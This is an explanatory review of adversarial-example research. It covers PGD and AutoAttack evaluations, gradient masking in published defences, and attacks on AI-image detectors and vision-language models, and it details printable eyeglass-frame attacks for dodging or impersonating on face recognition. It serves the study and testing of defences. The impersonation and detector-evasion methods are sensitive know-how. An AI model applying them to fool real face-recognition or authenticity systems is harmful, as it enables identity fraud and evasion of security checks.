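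The case for PGD as a sufficient test assumes only that no realistic attacker will find a much worse perturbation than PGD does. PGD doesn't have to find the worst possible perturbation, so the fact that a local maximum may not be the global one is not enough to refute the case.

### The models trained against PGD

The conjecture also implies that a network trained against PGD should withstand other attacks. Mądry and colleagues tested this on one network for each dataset. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

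| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% | – |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest transfer attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |

Carlini and Wagner's loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score. Neither attacks using this loss nor transfer attacks lowered accuracy more than the strongest ordinary PGD attack, as the conjecture predicts.

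These were strong results for 2017. Adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD by about 42 percentage points over ordinary training of the same network design, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 8 points. It also needed a large network. A narrower CIFAR-10 network scored 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under the same attack, and the smallest MNIST networks gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples.

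Measured accuracy also depends on the number of steps and restarts in the attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 4.2 points when the attack went from 7 steps to 20, so a test that reused the 7-step attack from training would have overstated the model's robustness. On MNIST, restarts also added errors, as the earlier comparison showed. This is hard to reconcile with the landscape experiment, because if every run reaches about the same loss, restarts should seldom change the outcome. Presumably, either some images have maxima with similar losses on both sides of the level at which the model's answer changes, or the losses vary more than they did for the handful of images in the experiment.

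### What agreement between runs can show

Similar maxima across 100,000 runs show that PGD gives consistent results. But all the runs use the same loss and the same kind of gradient step, so if one is likely to miss a higher maximum, the others may well miss it too.

Even a large number of random starts helps less than one might expect, because the space is so large. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values. A region that spans 98% of each pixel's permitted range takes up only $0.98^{784}$ of the permitted volume, about one part in eight million, so 100,000 random starts would probably all miss it. PGD can still enter such a region from a start outside it, but only if the gradients lead there.

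Exact solvers can reveal what PGD misses on small networks. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once these states are fixed, the network is linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent each state as a 0-or-1 variable and search the combinations, ruling out most of them in advance. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the perturbation budget.

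They compared the solver with PGD on several MNIST networks, but not on those of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives results for one network design, retrained for each budget by minimising a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss. The error rates include images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| Budget | Error rate under PGD | True worst-case error rate | Share of errors PGD missed |
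|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

PGD also missed some errors on a network trained against PGD, where it found an error rate of 9.03% and the true rate was 9.74%. It missed errors most often on images whose nearest adversarial example was only just within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a designer could exploit this by training a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie near the edge of the budget, which would make the network look robust to PGD while it was still vulnerable.

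*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) examines a case where PGD missed an adversarial example. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts could not make a network misclassify a handwritten 8, but an exact solver found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify it as a 2. This perturbation lay in a corner of the permitted region. PGD's steps were too large to settle there, so the attack bounced between the edges, and over much of the region the gradient did not point toward that corner.

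So a network that survives PGD may still be fooled by some permitted perturbation. These results do not refute the conjecture, because an exact solver is not a gradient attack. But a real attacker could also run such a solver, at least against small networks. Tjeng and colleagues checked the full MNIST test set for two of their networks in about 10 hours each on eight processors.

### Later attacks on the same models

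Mądry's group released an MNIST model and a CIFAR-10 model, trained in the same way as those in the paper, and invited other researchers to attack them. *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), both by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, ranked the attacks on the respective models until 2022. Croce and Hein retested both models in 2020 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD.

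| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
| PGD with restarts | 89.62% (50 runs) | 45.21% (10 runs) |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Best ranked attack | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

The conjecture was nearly right for these two models. A single run of PGD overstated their robustness by 3 to 5 percentage points, but PGD with restarts came within 2 points of the lowest accuracy in the table. On MNIST, reaching that lowest accuracy took nearly four more years of attempts. One of the strongest MNIST entries, which reduced accuracy to 88.13%, was PGD with a better way of choosing where to start.

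The maxima that PGD finds can be similar to one another and still fall short of the loss a gradient attack can reach, which weakens the reasoning for treating PGD as a sufficient test. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum on 1,000 test images for each model, using seven fixed step sizes. Every version levelled off at a lower loss than their own variant, which also relies on gradients but adjusts the step size as it goes.

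The MNIST model was also more vulnerable to an attack without gradients than to the best gradient attack, contrary to expectation. In Croce and Hein's test, Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores, cut its accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack cut it to 90.57%. On CIFAR-10 the best gradient attack was stronger, as expected, cutting accuracy to 44.28% compared with 53.10% for Square Attack. The MNIST model's first layer may be part of the reason. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way used only 3 of the layer's 32 filters, each of which outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. The gradient is also zero below that threshold, so PGD can't detect that brightening the pixel further might help, whereas a random search can find this by chance. This would be a mild, accidental case of *gradient masking*, in which a model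 has weaknesses that its gradients don't help an attacker find.

Both models had been trained against PGD, and the landscape experiment covered only networks trained that way or in the ordinary way. A sufficient test would also have to work on other kinds of defence, including ones whose gradients are much less informative.

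## The case that PGD is only a minimum test

If PGD finds an altered image that fools a model, the image proves a weakness, because anyone can measure the perturbation, run the model on the image and see the mistake. If PGD finds no such image, either none exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed one, and there is no way to tell which from the result alone. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, so a single working attack is enough to refute a defence.

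Later attacks on Mądry and colleagues' own models found few adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but on many other defences PGD missed nearly all the adversarial examples.

### How PGD fails on a weak model

PGD fails when gradient masking makes a model's gradients zero, random or misleading. Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that results from a defence's design, and they found three causes of it.

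*Shattered gradients* come from operations that are discontinuous or numerically unstable. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.68 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A brightness of 0.69 gets the same code, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But a brightness of 0.71, which a budget of 8/255 allows, adds a seventh one and may change the model's answer. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the model's output and substituted a continuous ramp when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% under the defence designers' own attack at the same budget.

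*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that make random choices. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of units in each layer, so a step that raises the loss under one selection may not raise it under the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step, and accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from very long computations. PixelDefend uses a generative model to rebuild each image before classifying it, and a gradient passed backwards through so many stages can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and considered an attack on the whole system too difficult. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the rebuilding stage and reduced accuracy to 9%.

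### A saturated loss

An ordinary network can also defeat PGD if its scores are far enough apart. For the correct label *y*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the score for label *i* and $p_i$ its probability. If the model is almost certain of the correct label, every multiplier in this formula is close to zero. That alone would do no harm, because PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. The trouble starts when the computer rounds the multipliers to exactly zero.

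The model scores the photograph of Ana 2 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0 for Carla. Suppose that some permitted perturbation lowers Ana's score by 0.6 and raises Ben's by 0.6. Multiplying all the model's scores by 200 never changes the ranking of the labels, so the new model gives the same answer as the old one on every image.

| | Original model | Scores multiplied by 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before the attack | 2, 1, 0 | 400, 200, 0 |
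| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Multipliers in the gradient | −0.335, 0.245, 0.090 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Scores after the perturbation | 1.4, 1.6, 0 | 280, 320, 0 |
| Answer after the perturbation | Ben | Ben |

The exact probability the second model gives Ben is about 10⁻⁸⁷, but the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer stores zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and PGD stays at its starting point. The model looks robust on this image, although it is exactly as weak as the original. Dividing the scores by 200 before computing the loss would restore the attack.

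Croce and Hein found that PGD overstated the robustness of a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The model's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under a version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, but their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they evidently used a stronger test than this version of PGD. When Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant, plain PGD gave a much more accurate estimate.

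Rescaling isn't always enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry re-tested a defence that assigns an image to the class whose fixed point is nearest to the image's internal representation. The largest score tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the distance to the fixed point of each wrong class in turn, which lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%.

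### Steps that are too small or too few

Even with good gradients, poor settings can make PGD fail. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence made of a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels. Its designers had tested it with ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so the steps added up to only one budget. Nothing in the design suggested gradient masking, so Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time.

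| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs | 7% |
| Followed by a boundary attack | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original, staying close to the border between right and wrong answers. It found adversarial examples for the last few images, but PGD with better settings had already removed most of the apparent robustness.

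The number of steps needed varies by model. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, though they mention cases that needed a million. They see little sense in a defence that withstands 100 steps but fails against 1,000, since hardly any real attacker could run only the smaller number.

### Published defences, tested again

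Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the budgets set in the original papers.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
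| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | 47% |

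The datasets and budgets differ, so the table is not a ranking. The last two rows both involve training on adversarial examples. Combining such training with a gradient-masking defence could even make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues cut it to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had been too weak to improve the network's robustness much.

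After this, researchers began to test their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had come with adaptive tests, and circumvented every one. For a network whose layers pass on only their largest outputs, combined with adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. For a set of classifiers based on error-correcting codes, it fell from 57% to less than 5%. For a defence that blends each image with others before classifying it, it fell from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly the 42.5% that the underlying network achieves without the defence.

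Many of these successful attacks used PGD. Athalye and colleagues used it for every ℓ∞ budget, after repairing the gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks as close as they could to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss. Mądry co-wrote both Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 paper and Carlini and colleagues' advice on testing. So the evidence is strong against relying on a standard PGD attack alone, but much weaker against using gradient steps. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and consider a test that uses only such attacks to be of very limited value.

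### Signs that the attack is at fault

A researcher can often detect gradient masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images;
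- random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The third sign is easy to check when the ℓ∞ budget is half the pixel range. An attacker can then turn any photograph into the same plain grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The error-correcting codes defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget. Its designers took the steep fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues recognised that 40% was impossible and traced the problem to an unstable chain of logarithms in the code.

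Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works either. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy their whole checklist. They also note that Mądry and colleagues' model, one of the strongest of its time, doesn't satisfy every item.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed many of the poor tests on how many choices researchers had to make. Their replacement, AutoAttack, fixes those choices in advance. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on that image.

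Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget, large enough to take any pixel value from one limit to the other. In a 100-step run, the algorithm checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. The attack therefore searches the permitted region widely at first, then more finely around the best point it has found.

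One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid saturation, the *difference-of-logits ratio*:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For Ana's photograph, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 200 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so the multiplication no longer blocks the attack. After the perturbation in the example, both models have a loss of 0.125, and a positive loss means that the model has made a mistake. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

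Of the other two attacks, FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, instead of the highest loss within a budget. Square Attack is the random search that did so well on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for that one it came within 0.03 percentage points. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They also tested nine randomised models, repeating the gradient computation at each step. Accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven.

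AutoAttack has since become a common standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 images per model and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and variety of attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and AttackBench compares implementations of attacks.

But AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. A model with the largest-outputs defence kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 8.0% under a longer run of Square Attack alone, measured on a sample of 500 images. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack cut accuracy to 0.16%, though on a different network. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence.

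### PGD as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PGD to test whether a new kind of system is vulnerable at all, and it works well for that. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, ran it at 8/255 on six detectors of AI-generated images, using 1,000 real and 1,000 generated pictures. The accuracy of the best detector, D3, fell from 83.9% to 1.75%. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the attacker can choose the label in nearly every case.

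The results for the other five detectors are less informative than they look, because their accuracies before the attack were between 37% and 52%, about what guessing would achieve. One of them, UFD, recognised only one of 1,000 generated pictures, so PGD's 100% success rate on its generated pictures refers to that one picture. The team's later paper, *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), covers twenty detectors and reports that perturbations of up to 8/255 reduce all of them to below 2%.

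The 2026 paper also uses an attack for the opposite purpose, to establish that something is safe. Its system certifies a picture as authentic only if no known image generator can closely reproduce it. To set the threshold for one generator, Hashmi and colleagues attacked a sample of generated pictures and raised the required score from 0.0365 to 0.038, so that at most 1% of the attacked pictures would pass. That limit depends on the strength of the attack. They acknowledge that a stronger optimiser could exceed the threshold and say that the defender would then have to recalibrate.

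Fox and colleagues' test of two open vision-language models shows that a high score under PGD is hard to interpret. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 500 questions about photographs.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

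Fox and colleagues note that Llama lost less accuracy than LLaVA, particularly at the larger budgets. A weak attack could produce the same pattern. Llama's accuracy rises from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget grows sixteenfold. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points could explain the rise, but a working attack should have clearly lowered accuracy. At a budget of 128/255, the attacker could have replaced every photograph with a grey rectangle, yet LLaVA still answered two thirds of the questions correctly. Models can guess the likely answers to some questions without a picture, so these results should be compared with the models' accuracy on blank images.

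The settings also limited the attack. Its five steps at the smallest budget could move each pixel value a total of 1.25 times the budget, and its thirty steps at the largest could move it about 1.9 times the budget. Later steps could therefore do little to correct earlier ones that went in the wrong direction. Without an attack, Llama scored 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, reports on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to details of their setup. The test shows that small perturbations can mislead both models, but it can't establish which is more robust.

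### What the path of an attack reveals

Recording the loss at each intermediate image in a PGD attack can reveal that the attack is faulty. On the largest-outputs defence, Tramèr and colleagues saw the loss jump up and down over 400 steps without rising reliably, and concluded that PGD was finding adversarial examples by luck.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examines whether such a record can also measure a model's robustness. Durgule trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested them with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts.

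| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD at 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Against PGD at 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule also tracked the loss during single attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracy at 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness. But the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks are about equally accurate, so one would expect similar curves. Curves recorded at 0.2 would be a fairer test.

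The directions of the gradients support the conclusion better. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was still at least as robust at both budgets, so more similar gradients do not indicate greater robustness.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks most clearly. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while many images survived all twenty on the network trained at 0.2. This is partly true by definition, since accuracy under the attack counts the images that survive every step. For images that eventually fail, the step count also distinguishes a model that fails immediately from one that fails later. Neither the step count nor accuracy can reveal an adversarial example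 that the attack never came near.

### How large the gap is

Defenders of PGD can reply that it takes little compute, is easy to reproduce and often gives results close to those of stronger attacks. On an image that no attack fools, PGD-20 takes 20 gradient steps, while AutoAttack can take 1,900 and then query the model 5,000 times. For plain adversarial training and its close variants, the extra computation changes the results little. The table gives some of Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

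| Training method | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| The same after pre-training | 57.4% | 57.23% | 54.92% |
| The same with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
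| Nearest-fixed-point defence | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |

In the first three rows, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy comes within 2.4 points of AutoAttack. In the last three, it overstates accuracy by 28 to 89 points. Two of these last three models had undergone a form of adversarial training, so the label "adversarial training" doesn't guarantee that PGD will be accurate. The PGD result doesn't guarantee it either, since a researcher who saw only the third column would rank bilateral adversarial training above all three models in the first three rows. To find out which group a new model belongs to, a researcher has to run the stronger attacks, or at least a different one.

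Changing PGD's loss function recovers much of the difference. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Automatic step sizes with the same loss lowered this only to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed steps but switching to Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares scores directly, lowered it to 50.42%, a drop several times as large, with essentially no extra computation. Automatic steps with the difference-of-logits ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%.

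Adversarial training is still the main defence that has held up under attacks of this kind. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in practice but says it scales poorly to large models and doesn't generalise to other kinds of attack. The accuracies above are also specific to a budget. Durgule's network trained at 0.1 was 73.0% accurate at that budget and 8.4% accurate at twice that budget. Carlini and colleagues expect a model that fails under small, evenly limited perturbations to fail under realistic attacks too, but they don't expect a model that withstands those perturbations to withstand realistic attacks.

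## The case for testing face recognition with attacks a person can wear

PGD and the stronger digital attacks all edit an image file, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do. Some researchers therefore argue that face recognition should be tested with attacks a person can wear, such as glasses, stickers or a face mask.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes digital from physical attacks by when they happen. A face recognition system takes a photograph, aligns and cleans up the image, and then runs the model. A digital attacker acts after the camera has captured the image, while a physical attacker acts before and can't control how the camera turns the scene into pixel values.

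### What a person in front of a camera can change

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured one obstacle to wearing a digital perturbation, the error introduced by printing and scanning it. A digital attack on VGGFace that could change any pixel on the face succeeded every time, with an average change of 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale. Printing and scanning perturbations introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as large. Even the usual PGD budget of 8 is about a third of that error.

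This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the effects of random errors mostly cancel. Kurakin and colleagues printed whole adversarial images, and photographs of the printouts still fooled a classifier. A more basic obstacle is that standard PGD changes the background as well as the face, and nobody can recolour their own skin pixel by pixel.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question the small budget itself. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found no compelling example. For face recognition they describe two more plausible situations:

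- Cameras and guards watch a site for a group of banned people, and the guards don't know the faces on the list. Any member of the group can try to enter in any disguise that still looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face.
- A thief wants to unlock a stolen phone. With nobody watching, the thief can show the camera anything at all.

In neither case does anyone compare the disguised face with the undisguised one, so the attacker has no reason to keep the difference small.

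Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, argue that an ℓ∞ budget, which limits how much each pixel can change, is a poor model of physical attacks. Physical attacks as different as eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs all cover part of the object. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can cover only a limited area, but can change the colours within it almost freely. Wu and colleagues also found that models trained against small perturbations resisted those perturbations much better than they resisted eyeglass frames, which they take as evidence that the budget doesn't match physical attacks.

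However, an attacker wouldn't necessarily choose an attack that a person can wear. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt the eyeglass frames, because an impostor at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fooled both the guard and the model, especially if the guard compares the visitor with the photograph that the system retrieves. Sharif and colleagues instead consider a situation in which onlookers only glance at the wearer. Someone in odd glasses can also blame the system for a mistake more plausibly than someone in heavy makeup can.

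### The eyeglass frame attack

Sharif and colleagues chose a thick eyeglass frame that covers about 6.5% of a 224-by-224 face image. Their white-box attacker uses gradient descent to compute a colour pattern for the front of the frame, starting from a single colour, such as yellow, and taking at most 300 steps. At each step, the attacker shifts the frame by up to three pixels and rotates it by up to four degrees, so that the pattern will still work if the glasses slip a little.

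For impersonation, the attacker looks for the pattern *r* that minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X} L(x+r,\,t) \;+\; \kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the target's name *t*, summed over a set *X* of photographs of the attacker. Using about 30 photographs instead of one makes the pattern less dependent on a particular pose or expression. To dodge recognition, the attacker replaces the first term with the negative of the loss on their own name.

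The second term is the *total variation*, which measures how abruptly the colours change:

$$\mathrm{TV}(r) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the value at row *i* and column *j*. A pixel that matches its neighbours below and to the right adds nothing, while one that differs from them by 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. Smooth patterns look more natural, and cameras capture them more accurately.

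The third term, the *non-printability score*, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of all colours, photographed it, and reduced the results to a set *P* of 30 printable colours. The score of a pixel with colour *c* is the product of its distances from all 30:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(c) = \prod_{p \in P} |c - p|$$

If *c* is one of the printable colours, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. A pattern's score is the sum of these products over its pixels. Printers also distort the colours they can produce, so the researchers recorded how each colour came out and chose the printer's input to compensate.

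They set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25 and did not search widely for better values because each run was slow. One step took about 53 seconds on a laptop, so 300 steps took 4.4 hours. Printing a frame on glossy paper cost about 22 cents.

### Results on screen and in front of a camera

The targets were three closed-set models. One was the original VGGFace, which covered 2,622 people. Sharif and colleagues built the other two from its early layers, using about 40 photographs per person, so that the models would recognise people who could wear the glasses. One of these covered ten people, five of them from the laboratory, and was 97.43% accurate on unaltered photographs. The other covered 143 people, including three of the researchers, and was 96.75% accurate.

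In the digital tests, the attacker edited only the frame area of existing photographs. Dodging succeeded on every photograph for all three models. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the two smaller models and in 55 of 60 on VGGFace. Sharif and colleagues suggest that impersonation is harder when a model is trained to recognize more people, because other identities may lie between the attacker and the target.

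For the physical tests, Sharif, Bhagavatula and their co-author Lujo Bauer wore the printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the model's probability for the target exceeds a threshold of 0.85 for the ten-person model or 0.90 for the larger one.

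| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
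| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The models recognised all three wearers in every photograph taken without adversarial glasses. With the glasses, dodging worked for all three, and four of the six impersonations worked on most photographs. But each percentage in the table comes from one person wearing one pair of frames on one occasion, so the table amounts to twelve trials, however many photographs were taken.

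Sharif needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to get his results on the ten-person model. With the normal frames, he did not dodge recognition in any photograph. He was the only person in that model's training photographs who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect the model had learned to associate glasses with him.

The 2016 study didn't test whether onlookers would notice the frames. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to generate patterns that fool the face model and resemble real eyeglass designs. It learned to make realistic patterns by training against a second network, which learned to tell real designs from generated ones. In a survey of 301 people, respondents judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 47% of the generated designs and about a third of those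 made by the 2016 method.

The generated frames also worked better on camera. Across four models and a wider range of head movements, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average and impersonation in 70%, compared with 67% and 31% for the 2016 method. The impersonation figures may overstate the new method's success, because the researchers sometimes chose another target at random after a failed attempt. Still, the 2016 method did much worse against these models, which had been trained on many more pictures of people in glasses, than it did in its original trial.

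### PGD with a mask

The frame attack and PGD solve almost the same problem. Tong and colleagues write both as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + M\delta,\; y)$$

*M* is a *mask matrix*, which has a 1 for every value the attacker may change and a 0 for every other value. Multiplying δ by *M* entry by entry erases any change outside the permitted area. Every entry of *M* is 1 in standard PGD, but only the entries where the frame lies are 1 in an attack using an eyeglass frame.

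The PGD algorithm needs only a small alteration. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is the ordinary image gradient multiplied by *M*, so a step becomes

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(M\,\nabla_x L(x+M\delta^t,\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient is now zero outside the frame, so those pixels never change. The budget of 255/255 makes the usual projection redundant inside the frame, so the attacker only has to clip values to the valid pixel range.

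With so large a budget, the skin under the frame no longer matters. The attacker is really choosing the frame's colours from scratch, and Wang and colleagues write the altered image as

$$x' = (1-M)\,x + M\,p$$

where *p* is the pattern. This is equivalent to the earlier formula when ε is the full range, but not for smaller budgets, where the original photograph still restricts the available colours. Wu and colleagues use such an intermediate budget, half the pixel range, in an attack that covers part of the image with a rectangle. They first slide a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the loss most, and then run PGD inside it.

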